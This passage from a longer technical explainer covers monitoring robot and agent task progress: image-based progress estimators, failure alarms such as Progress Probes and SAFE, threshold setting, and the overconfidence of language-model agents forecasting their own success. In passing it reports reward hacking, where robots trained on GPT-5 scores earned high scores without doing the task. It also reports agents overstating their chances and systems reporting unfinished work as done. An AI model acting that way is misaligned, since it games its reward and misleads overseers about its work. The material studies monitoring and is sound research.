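The console could also have shown how uncertain the position was becoming. If it had drawn a circle around the ship and widened the radius by one mile for every hour without a satellite fix, the radius would have been about 33 miles by the time of the grounding, easily enough to include the shoal. The officers would have seen hours earlier that the ship might not be in the traffic lane. The exact growth rate matters less than having the circle grow at all, because a ship's symbol on a detailed map looks equally precise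 whether the last fix is a minute or a day old.

The label has to be where people use the estimate, but they may still miss it there. The letters "DR" were on the receiver's display for almost the whole voyage. The officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they hadn't noticed them, although they were presumably reading the coordinates for their hourly plots from the same display. The NTSB therefore asked for alarms that continue until someone silences them and for a clear announcement to the crew when position data become invalid. These measures would have suited a ship that drifted for more than a day, but a label could not have stopped the Cruise car, which moved off again before anyone could have read it.

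## Judging robot progress from images and raising an alarm

A robot arm that folds shirts can use its cameras to estimate progress, since it has no route to measure. A person can tell roughly how much work is left by looking at a half-folded shirt, and researchers train models to make the same judgment from recordings of the task, with a progress figure for every frame.

The easiest way to get those figures is to calculate them from elapsed time. If a successful demonstration lasts *T* seconds, the frame at time *t* gets the label *t*/*T*, so the frame at 40 seconds in a 100-second recording counts as 40% done. Nobody has to watch the videos to label them, which helps when a dataset contains a million.

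Progress labels based on elapsed time keep rising even when the task doesn't advance. Suppose a demonstrator folding a shirt stops 30 seconds into a 100-second demonstration and pauses for 20 seconds. The shirt looks the same throughout the pause, but its label climbs from 30% to 50%. A model that judges single frames will learn to answer about 40% for all of these frames. A model that judges several frames in a row may learn something worse, that a robot can make progress while nothing changes.

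Clock labels can still be useful. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ProgVLA*, used one to help train a small robot-control model, which raised the model's average success rate on one benchmark by 2.3 percentage points, to 91.1%. Their label depends on the number of time steps left in the demonstration, divided by 500, so a 200-step demonstration starts at 60% and a 500-step one at zero, even if both show the same task.

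Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, defined progress as the share of a task's steps that are complete. In a five-step task, the end of the second step is always 40%, however long the first two steps took. This landmark count gives long and short steps equal weight, but within each step the progress label still rises with elapsed time.

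They also paired videos with task descriptions that match only their beginning. For example, a video might show a robot washing a cup and putting it in a cupboard, while the description asks for a clean cup in the microwave. The progress label stops rising when the robot heads for the cupboard. Without such examples, a model could learn to give a rising score to any video of a busy robot.

Failed runs are harder to label, because the last frame isn't 100% and nobody knows the right figure. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their model to compare two videos and pick the one that better completes the task, which requires knowing only that one run succeeded and the other failed. The model takes eight frames from each video, so it can't simply prefer the longer one. It learns percentages from successful runs, where they are based on elapsed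 time, and learns about failures from the comparisons. The training data contain more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. On average, Robometer was 32% better than the best earlier models at distinguishing successful runs from poorer ones.

Many of these models also provide the reward when robots learn by trial and error. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, found that robots trained on scores from general-purpose models such as GPT-5 quickly learned to earn high scores without doing the task. Their own specialised model was harder to exploit, and robots that learned from its scores alone succeeded at 24 of 40 new tasks. Still, a score used to train a robot is a poor choice for monitoring it at runtime, because the robot may have learned to produce scenes that the model scores wrongly.

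### Progress from a single image

*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can judge progress without special training. The test used 3,325 images from 240 recordings of robots handling objects. For each image, a model received a demonstration of the whole task, either as key frames or as written steps, and had to estimate the percentage of the task completed. If the image and the demonstration didn't match, the correct answer was "N/A".

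Most of the 14 models tested did badly when the image came from a different camera than the demonstration. The table shows how well some models ordered the images from each recording, where 1 means perfect order and 0 means no relation to the correct order.

| Model | Same camera | Different camera |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.73 | 0.29 |
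| ProgressLM-3B, trained for this task | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The two Qwen models seem to have relied on finding the most similar picture in the demonstration, which stops working when the camera moves. Even GPT-5, which kept the images in order, gave less accurate percentages from a new angle.

Written demonstrations were harder than key frames, and GPT-5's score fell from 0.89 to 0.56. In one task, the robot handles a pot lid both before and after it takes a pumpkin out of the pot. To place an image of the robot with the lid, a model has to work out from the text where the pumpkin should be at each point, which key frames show directly.

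Many models also tended to output the same few figures, such as 0%, 50% and 100%. If a progress display relied on a model that output 50% for most of a run, a robot working normally would look stalled.

Most models gave a percentage even when the image didn't match the demonstration. But a model that refuses more often isn't necessarily better. Intern3.5-VL-38B was fairly good at spotting mismatches, but it refused 38% of the images that had an answer. When the demonstration consisted of key frames, it refused 51% of the answerable images from a different camera and fewer than 1% of those from the same camera, so it apparently often mistook a new angle for a different task.

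Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model, ProgressLM-3B, to find the closest step in the demonstration and then judge whether the image comes before or after it. Averaged over both kinds of demonstration, it beat GPT-5 on accuracy and order, although it gave no answer for 12% of answerable images from a different camera. Training on the right task seems to matter more here than model size.

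The other models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better. The benchmark is also limited, since it bases its correct answers between key steps on elapsed time and covers only tasks in which progress rises steadily.

### Mistakes and recoveries

When a robot drops a bottle, its progress estimate should fall. To teach models to recognize lost progress, Liang and colleagues and several other groups play part of a successful video backwards and label it with decreasing progress values. But a reversed video of a robot picking up a bottle shows the gripper setting it down gently and letting go, which looks very different from a bottle slipping and rolling away.

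Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore collected real mistakes for *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. Their dataset, ReSTEP, has 3,156 recordings of a robot that either turns parcels over to show their labels or scans and stores medicine bottles. Annotations mark each stage and each mistake, such as a dropped object or a grasp that closes on nothing. The robot makes mistakes in 263 recordings but completes the task in all 3,156.

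Each stage covers a fixed part of the progress scale. The label rises steadily through the stage, falls at the same rate during a mistake, and then rises faster to reach the end of the stage on time. Suppose a stage runs from 20% to 60% and lasts 400 frames, so the label rises by 0.1 percentage points per frame. At frame 200, when the label has reached 40%, the robot makes a mistake that lasts 50 frames, and the label falls to 35%. It then has 150 frames to reach 60%, so it rises by about 0.17 points per frame.

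A label that falls during a mistake is better than one that keeps climbing while the bottle is on the floor. But the size of the fall depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work it undoes. If the bottle slips out in half a second, or 15 frames, the label falls by only 1.5 points, even if the robot has to repeat the whole grasp. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are a proxy for setbacks.

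Their model, REMORA, also addresses the problem that one image can fit two stages. A robot holding a bottle above the table might be about to scan it, at 30%, or might have just scanned it, at 60%. A model that outputs a single number tends to average the two and output 45%, which fits neither stage. REMORA instead gives a probability for each of 201 progress values, so it can put half the probability near 30% and half near 60%. It then picks the peak closest to its previous estimate, so if that was 28%, it picks 30%. It also keeps a small memory of earlier images, which may show whether the scan has happened.

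Choosing the closest peak could make an early error persist, much as the HAKUTO-R lander rejected correct readings because it relied on a wrong altitude estimate. If REMORA wrongly jumps to 60%, it will stay near there as long as that peak exists. But on the bottle task, the rule reduced the average error to 3.3 percentage points, from 6.0 when Wang and colleagues used the middle of the same distribution. On the parcel task, the error was about 1.1 points with either method.

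SARM, an earlier progress estimator trained on the same labels as REMORA, had an average error of 3.5 points for bottles and 1.8 for parcels. REMORA was therefore only slightly more accurate on the harder task, and SARM put the bottle images in slightly better order. REMORA's estimates had about a third as much jitter, which is useful for a runtime monitor because a jittery estimate can cross an alarm threshold by accident.

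These averages are a poor measure of how well either model handles mistakes. Mistakes take up about 3% of the bottle task's labelled frames and less than 0.1% of the parcel task's, so a model could miss them all and still have a low average error. The test sets contain only 26 runs with mistakes. Every recording ends in success, so ReSTEP can't show what happens to the estimate when a robot never recovers.

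### Alarms for erratic and stuck robots

A runtime monitor turns a progress estimate into an alarm by comparing it with the progress the robot should have made by then. This comparison needs only records of earlier runs, unlike a self-assessment that checks whether a robot's design assumptions still hold. But a robot can also fail by acting erratically, and a progress estimate may reveal this too late.

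*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor from 2024 that uses a separate detector for each problem. The detector for erratic action compares successive plans made by the robot's policy, which is the model that chooses its actions. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, the robot may be about to hit it.

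Each time the robot plans, Sentinel samples many possible plans and measures how much they differ from the previous ones where they overlap in time. It adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold that 95% of successful runs stay below.

A stalled robot can easily pass this consistency check. If it keeps pushing against a box lid that won't close, each plan may agree perfectly with the one before. In simulations where most failures involved a lack of progress, the check caught only 44% of the failures. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is failing, based on the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. Together, the two detectors caught 93% of the failures, but the false alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher.

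GPT-4o needed video to judge progress in a simulated box-closing task. When it received only one image, it raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones. With the video, it raised no alarm in 91% of the successful runs. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, which Agia considers acceptable because a lack of progress rarely needs an immediate response. That is reasonable for a robot that has stopped in front of a box, but less so for one that is pressing hard on it.

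Agia also reports a test with a real robot that pushed a chair under a table. Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised a false alarm in one of 10 successful runs. This is encouraging, but with so few runs, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

### How Progress Probes work

Running a large vision-language model next to the robot is slow and expensive. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, found that they could get a progress estimate almost for free from the robot's own policy. They used π0.5, an open-source vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. On the way from images to movements, it calculates thousands of internal numbers called activations. The method has five steps:

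1. Record the activations during successful demonstrations, and label each moment with the share of time left, 1 − *t*/*T*. The label falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.
2. Fit a linear readout, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to estimate the share of the task left. It has only about 2,000 adjustable numbers.
3. During a new run, calculate the share that should be left, 1 − *t*/*μ*, where *μ* is the average length of a successful run.
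4. Subtract the expected share from the estimated share. The result is the robot's lag.
5. Raise an alarm when the lag passes a threshold.

The label in step 1 is a clock label and has the same faults as any other, but they do less harm here because the readout doesn't receive the time. It has to estimate progress from the current activations. The time is used only in step 3, where a task that looks half done when it should be nearly finished shows up as a lag.

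Suppose successful runs take 40 seconds on average and the threshold is 0.3. The robot is on pace for 20 seconds, and then its gripper jams. The estimated share left stays at 0.5 while the expected share keeps falling. At 32 seconds the expected share is 0.2, so the lag is 0.3 and the alarm sounds, 12 seconds after the stall began.

An alarm is practically impossible in the first 12 seconds, because the lag takes that long to reach 0.3 even if the robot never starts the task and the estimate stays at 1. A slow run also triggers the alarm, even if it is going well. At 52 seconds the expected share is −0.3, so the lag is 0.3 even if the estimate shows nothing left to do. The monitor therefore detects both delays and stalls but can't distinguish them.

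Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the method on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. They report AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure as more alarming than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The AUROC was 0.909 for whole runs and 0.788 for single moments, where the monitor has to distinguish moments after a failure from all others.

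Some of the success on whole runs may come from elapsed time alone, since a failed run can continue until its time limit and the lag tends to grow with every second past the average length. The comparison didn't include a plain timer, so it doesn't show how much the readout adds.

At a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor caught none of the failures in the first quarter of the run, 19% by the halfway point and 64% by the end. When it caught a failure, it did so 60% of the way through the run on average. That may be early enough to save time on a stalled robot, but it is often too late to prevent damage, such as a dropped glass breaking.

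### The coffee beans

Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran 120 tests with a real robot arm, 20 for each of six tasks. The AUROC for single moments was 0.87 for stacking blocks and 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy, but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans into a bowl. The last score is much worse than guessing, because the monitor usually scored successful moments as more alarming than failed ones.

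They suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. This could explain a score near 0.5, but not one as low as 0.26. Perhaps the robot pours faster when it spills, which the monitor would score as ahead of schedule. Strangely, when they trained the readout without any coffee-bean demonstrations, its AUROC on the same task rose to 0.84. With only ten failures per task, these figures could vary a lot by chance.

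The task also shows a basic limit of this kind of alarm. A robot can tip the cup at the right moment and empty it on time but leave half the beans on the table. It has stayed on schedule without doing what the person wanted. To catch this, a monitor would have to check where the beans are.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report that Progress Probes have an average AUROC of 0.78 over the six real tasks, the highest of any monitor they tested, but the plain mean of the six figures is 0.72. A version of FAIL-Detect, which flags activations unlike those in successful runs, does better, with a plain mean of 0.76. Progress Probes still seem to work about as well as monitors that need more computation, but it is less certain that they are the best on real robots.

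### Monitors that learn from failures

A monitor can also learn directly from failures. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trained a small neural network on successful and failed runs to predict from a policy's activations whether a run would fail. One version scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, while another, an LSTM, keeps a memory of earlier moments. Neither estimates progress. In simulations, the version without memory had an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks seen in training and 0.78 on new ones.

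Bhardwaj and colleagues ran SAFE and Robometer on the same simulated runs as their own monitor. They tested Robometer both as released and after further training on these tasks. The last three columns show results at a 5% false alarm rate, and the detection time is an average over the failures each monitor caught.

| Monitor | AUROC, whole runs | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end | Average detection time |
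|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0.909 | 19% | 64% | 60% of the run |
| SAFE without memory | 0.930 | 8% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE with memory | 0.923 | 37% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer as released | 0.779 | 8% | 33% | 67% |
| Robometer with further training | 0.922 | 34% | 72% | 56% |

Methods with similar AUROC can differ greatly in how early they catch failures. The two versions of SAFE have nearly the same AUROC, but the one with memory catches more than four times as many failures by the halfway point. The version with memory is the better choice for a robot that handles glass, even though the other catches slightly more failures by the end.

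Progress Probes catch fewer failures than SAFE, but they need no failed runs for training. This helps with a new task, because otherwise someone would have to let the robot fail dozens of times first. Robometer needs further training to perform comparably, and each estimate takes about half a second, roughly 20,000 times as long as a linear readout of activations the policy has already calculated.

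Another weakness of SAFE is that its training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, although a robot that drops a carrot just before reaching the bowl may have done everything right until then. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, instead trained a monitor to find the most suspicious moment in each failed run and score it higher than the most suspicious moment in a successful one. In their simulations, this was about 19 percentage points more accurate than labelling every moment of a failed run as a failure.

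On a real robot that handled cubes, SAFE without memory was 99% accurate on tasks from its training but only 80% accurate on new ones. The monitor that Park and colleagues trained was 97% accurate on training tasks and 91% accurate on new ones. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. A monitor's accuracy on familiar tasks can therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on new ones.

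### Setting the threshold

All of these monitors need a threshold, and developers usually set it from successful runs. A simple method is to record the highest score in each of 100 successful runs and choose a threshold that 95 of those scores fall below. Gu and colleagues use a more refined version called conformal prediction, in which the threshold changes over the course of the run because a score that is normal near the end may be alarming near the start.

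If new runs resemble the runs used to set the threshold, conformal prediction guarantees that the false alarm rate will average no more than the chosen level, such as 5%. It does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch. The guarantee no longer holds when the robot gets a new task or someone moves a camera, and a monitor is most useful after changes like these.

With *n* successful runs, the standard method can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/(*n* + 1). Agia had 10 successful runs for setting the chair robot's threshold, so the lowest rate the method could guarantee was about 9%. Guaranteeing 1% takes at least 99 successful runs.

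### How many alarms are real

A 5% false alarm rate sounds low, but what it means in practice depends on how often the robot fails. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *c* the share of failures that the monitor catches, and *f* the false alarm rate. Then:

share of alarms that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table uses the simulation results for Progress Probes, with *c* at 64% and *f* at 5%, and assumes 1,000 runs.

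| Runs that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the simulation | 320 | 25 | 93% |
| 10% | 64 | 45 | 59% |
| 1% | about 6 | about 50 | 11% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows, but at a 1% failure rate about eight of every nine alarms are false, because there are 99 successful runs for every failure. A test with as many failures as successes makes the alarms look far more trustworthy than they would be on a reliable robot.

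Many robots of this kind still fail often. According to Gu and colleagues, vision-language-action models succeed 80 to 90% of the time on familiar tasks and 30 to 60% of the time on new ones. At those rates, most alarms would be real. As the robots improve, a growing share of the alarms will be false unless the monitors improve too.

The absence of an alarm is also somewhat informative. If 10% of all runs fail, about 4% of the runs without an alarm fail. If 1% of all runs fail, about 0.4% of the runs without an alarm fail. In both cases, the absence of an alarm lowers the estimated risk of failure by about 60%, but it doesn't show that the task is done.

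A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also catch fewer failures and catch them later. If 1% of runs fail and the monitor still catches 64% of those failures, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.65% for half of the alarms to be real. A developer would need at least 153 successful runs to guarantee a rate that low.

As with Opportunity's slip check, whether an alarm that is right 11% of the time is worth having depends on the consequences of stopping and of not stopping. If stopping always prevents the damage, the alarm is worthwhile when the damage would be more than about nine times as bad as a needless stop. Many false alarms are acceptable if each one only makes a robot pause for two seconds before it pours acid, but far fewer are acceptable if each one calls a person away from other work.

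A designer can have a slower, more accurate model check each alarm before anyone responds. Suppose this second check confirms 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones. At a 1% failure rate, the 1,000 runs would then produce about six real alarms and five false ones. The slow model would run only 56 times, and the system would still catch about 58% of the failures. This calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true if they share a camera.

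## Robots and agents that predict their own success

An alarm warns an operator that a run seems to be going badly. Operators also need to know how likely a system is to succeed, sometimes before it starts. A self-assessment is the system's own estimate of its chance of success. How an operator can use that estimate depends on when it arrives.

Later estimates of a robot's success can draw on more evidence, but the operator has fewer ways to act on them. Suppose a delivery robot estimates a 60% chance of reaching a customer on time. Before the trip, the operator can choose another route, send a different robot or wait for snow to melt. During the trip, the operator can take over the controls or warn the customer. Afterwards, an estimate can only help the operator decide which results to check, which still matters because some systems report work as finished when it isn't.

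### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. If it gives each of ten tasks an 80% chance of success, about eight should succeed. If only five do, it was overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ten tasks are too few to measure calibration reliably, though, because even a well-calibrated system would succeed at six or fewer about one time in eight.

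Researchers often use the expected calibration error to measure how closely a system's predicted chances of success match its actual success rates. They group similar forecasts, find the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of forecasts in its group. Suppose a robot predicts a 90% chance of success on each of 60 tasks and succeeds at 75% of them, then predicts a 50% chance on each of 40 other tasks and succeeds at 45% of them. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

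A system can be well calibrated but unable to tell easy tasks from hard ones, or the reverse. A robot that succeeds on 80% of its trips and reports "80%" before every trip is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. Another robot might report 99% before every trip that succeeds and 98% before every trip that fails. Its AUROC is 1, but it is badly calibrated, because every trip it rates at 98% fails.

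### Checking a robot's assumptions

A robot's software relies on many assumptions, for example that the camera image is clear, that the wheels turn at the expected speed and that nothing else in the room moves. The robot is more likely to fail when these are false. Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, turn this into a forecast in five steps:

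1. The designers list the assumptions behind the robot's mapping, planning and control programs.
2. They write a check for each assumption they can test while the robot works. They add a few progress checks, such as average speed, to catch problems that the list misses.
3. The robot performs the task many times, both normally and with deliberate faults. For each moment, the designers record the check results and a delay factor, which is the time the robot still needed divided by the time its planner expected.
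4. In a new run, the program finds the past moments with the most similar check results and uses their delay factors to predict the total time.
5. The probability of success is the share of these predictions that meet the deadline, with closer matches counting for more.

The formula for step 4 is:

predicted total time = time elapsed + planner's remaining time × delay factor

Suppose the deadline is 150 seconds, 40 seconds have passed and the planner's estimate for the remaining work is 60 seconds. Five equally close matches have delay factors of 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2.5 and 3, which give total times of 100, 112, 130, 190 and 220 seconds. Three of the five meet the deadline, so the robot reports a 60% chance of success.

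Cao and colleagues tested the method on three systems. One was a simulated robot that had to drive to its charger, with 82 runs for training and 82 in different mazes for testing. Another simulated robot crossed a grid maze with partly wrong information about the maze or its own abilities. The third was a real Sawyer robot arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks, with 30 training runs and 30 test runs. In all three, the forecasts separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allowed time.

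For the charger and the blocks, the assumption checks detected problems much earlier than the progress checks. An overhead camera showed the whole workspace, so the assumption checks could detect a bad image before it had slowed the robot down. When the experimenters added camera noise after a trouble-free minute of driving, the forecast from the assumption checks dropped immediately, while the forecast from the progress checks stayed high for a long time because the robot had done so well until then.

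But the progress checks worked better when a person kept moving the blocks just before the arm could grasp them. The check for unexpected movement didn't work properly, so the assumption checks alone kept forecasting success. With the progress checks included, the program forecast failure within about 40 seconds. Using both kinds of check makes sense but takes work. For the charger robot, the self-assessment needed more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the programs that drove the robot.

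*Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) added a second-level assessment that estimates whether the original forecast of success or failure is correct. It uses four inputs: how similar the closest past moments are to the current one, how high the original forecast's confidence was, how much of the predicted total time has passed, and how much of the task is complete.

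| Assessment | Charger: AUROC | Charger: calibration error | Blocks: AUROC | Blocks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| Original, with more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second-level | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The AUROC figures aren't directly comparable, because the second-level assessment separates correct forecasts from incorrect ones rather than successful runs from failed ones. Its low calibration error is still useful, because if it gives a forecast a 90% chance of being correct, an operator can take that number more or less literally. A simpler correction that only rescales the original probabilities had an equally low calibration error on the charger task, but it can't identify which forecasts are doubtful.

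### Simulating the task in advance

A robot with a simulator can try out a task before doing it. This is part of Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework that divides a robot's confidence into five factors:

- whether the robot has understood the command
- how well its model of the world matches reality
- how good its planning method is compared with a trusted one
- whether the plan is likely to produce the result the operator requires
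- how similar tasks have gone before

The fourth factor is outcome assessment. The operator sets a requirement, such as arriving within 60 seconds, and the robot simulates the task many times. The program weighs the good outcomes against the bad ones by how far each is from the requirement, then converts the balance into a confidence label from "very bad" to "very good". Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used 100 simulations per task for a robot crossing a grid with craters, and found that teams failed less often when the operator saw the result first.

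This score depends on how far the simulated trips beat or miss the time limit, as well as how often, so it can differ from the probability of success. Suppose the limit is 60 seconds, and eight of ten simulated trips take 50 seconds while the other two take 100. The robot meets the limit 80% of the time, but the eight good trips beat it by a total of 80 seconds and the two bad ones miss it by the same total, so the robot should report only "fair" confidence. That is reasonable if long delays are much worse than short ones, but an operator who reads "fair" as a 50% chance will underestimate how often the robot will meet the limit.

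### Reassessing after a surprise

A robot's assessment made before a trip goes out of date when something blocks the route. Repeatedly rerunning the robot's simulations to update it can be slow. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), each reassessment took 46 seconds on average, even with only ten simulated runs. The robot therefore reassesses only when its observations differ enough from its model's predictions.

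The robot saves the predictions from its first simulations, and every second it compares them with its actual position. It measures the difference with the surprise index, which is the total probability of all observations less likely than the one it made. The index is 1 for the most expected observation and close to 0 for a very surprising one.

Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 10 m along its route, with a standard deviation of 1 m, but it is only at 8 m. Under a normal distribution, the chance of being more than 2 m off in either direction is about 4.6%, so the surprise index is 0.046. That is below a threshold of 0.05, so the robot runs new simulations from its current position and reports the result. The check takes only about 0.003 seconds because the robot checks each coordinate separately and assumes a normal distribution. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment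 in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) notes that, in general, the calculation has to cover every combination of the observed variables.

This check can also detect a stall, because the simulation supplies the expected pace. If a robot that should be moving at 0.5 m/s stops at a wall, it falls 2 m behind in four seconds and triggers a reassessment. If the simulation includes a red light, waiting there is expected. Even with a perfectly accurate model, a threshold of 0.05 triggers a reassessment by chance in about one check in 20, or three times a minute if the checks are independent. A higher threshold keeps the assessment more up to date but takes more computing time.

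*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes an earlier simulation in which a robot chose among three delivery points in terrain with craters and dust. When the obstacles changed after ten steps, the robot made more deliveries if it reassessed its competency than if it relied on its first assessment. Reassessing made no difference when the obstacles stayed the same.

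The 2024 experiments included a real wheeled robot. Its surprise index averaged 0.91 when its model included the sandbags on its route, 0.60 when the model left them out, and 0.26 when an unexpected box blocked the way. Conlon and colleagues also ran ten demonstrations in which the robot stopped at a box and reported "very bad confidence". After the operator drove it around the box, the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip by itself. The operator was one of the researchers, and the box carried a tag that the robot could recognise, so the demonstrations show that the method can work but not how well it would work on a street.

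### Forecasts by language-model agents

An operator can ask a language-model agent how likely it is to succeed, but in studies so far the answer has usually been too high. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve.

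Each model also received a series of nine job offers, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Each job had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. A job is worth taking if the chance of success is above 50%. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut back to accepting about half the jobs, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero.

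Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected forecasts of success before, during and after 100 harder coding tasks. A separate agent, running on the same model as the one doing the task, made each forecast. Before the task, it could read the code but not run it. During the task, it reviewed the work so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished code change. In another version of the final review, they told it to look for bugs before giving a probability.

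| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before | A quarter of the way | Three quarters of the way | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Before attempting these tasks, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it succeeded on 22% of them.

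Forecasts fell during the task about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the decline may not reflect growing realism and was a poor reason to stop a run. Barkan and colleagues found a different trend when they asked agents for a new forecast after every tool call on 499 coding tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The two studies used different models, tasks and instructions, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference.

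Seeing the finished code didn't seem to help either. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC was 0.62 before the task and 0.58 afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.64 before and 0.55 afterwards. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code may reassure the reviewer too much.

Looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. In one case, an agent doing an ordinary review gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. An agent looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new data and gave the fix a 25% chance, and the fix did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, looking for bugs lowered forecasts for good and bad code almost equally, so subtracting 12 points from every forecast would have had much the same effect.

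Newer models are still overconfident. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to forecast their success before working on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, overestimated its success by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

The small models' forecasts were at most slightly higher than GLM-5.2's, and some were lower. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 forecast a success rate of about 86% and solved 73% of tasks, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B forecast about 80% and solved 42%. On one task from the harder benchmark, both models forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The forecasts seem to depend more on how hard a task looks than on the model's ability.

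Training can make forecasts more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its chance of eventual success at every step of simulated household tasks. Part of the training reward was 1 − (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Exaggerated forecasts lower this part of the reward on average. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.79 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70.

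The expected calibration error fell from 42 points to below 12, and the agent still completed tasks as often as before. The agent had mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail, and it remained much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Its forecasts can help an operator decide whether to give it a task, but they are less useful for deciding whether to stop it partway through.

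### When the forecast repeats the plan's mistake

A weakness of many of these methods is that the system judges its chances with the same model of the world that it used to plan. Suppose a delivery robot plans a route over an icy footbridge, but its model doesn't include the ice. The robot simulates the trip 100 times on a dry bridge, arrives on time in every simulation and reports "very good confidence". Running more simulations would not help, because they would all leave out the ice.

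Assumption-alignment tracking relies on past runs instead of a simulator, but those runs can be just as incomplete. In one test, Cao and colleagues damaged the charger robot's wheels so badly that it drove in circles. The checks detected the problem, but the program kept predicting success for a long time because its training runs had included only milder faults, which the robot could often overcome. The second-level assessment might help because it accounts for how unfamiliar the situation is, but its developers did not report a separate test with damage this severe.

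The surprise check partly solves the problem because it compares the model with observations that don't come from the model. However, the robot notices the ice only when it starts to slip, and then simulates the rest of the trip with a model that may still be wrong. Conlon and colleagues point out that a sensor may detect an obstacle without showing whether it is a cardboard box the robot can drive over or a block of concrete.

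Similarly, a language-model agent that misunderstands a bug report may write the wrong fix and then approve it for the same reason. Asking a different model only partly helps. In 87% of cases, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed before a coding task on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. The forecasts agreed because they had the same error, as did the two position calculations on the Royal Majesty.

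Actual results are a better check. An operator can record each forecast and its outcome. If tasks with a 90% forecast succeed only 60% of the time, the operator can treat later 90% forecasts as 60%, as long as the new tasks resemble the old ones. A correction of this kind reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's final reviews from 42 points to 1. But rescaling can't improve the AUROC, which was 0.58, so the corrected forecasts still barely separated good code from bad. An operator with 100 changes to review would know that about 35 work, but would have little idea which ones.

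## How language-model agents track work and notice loops

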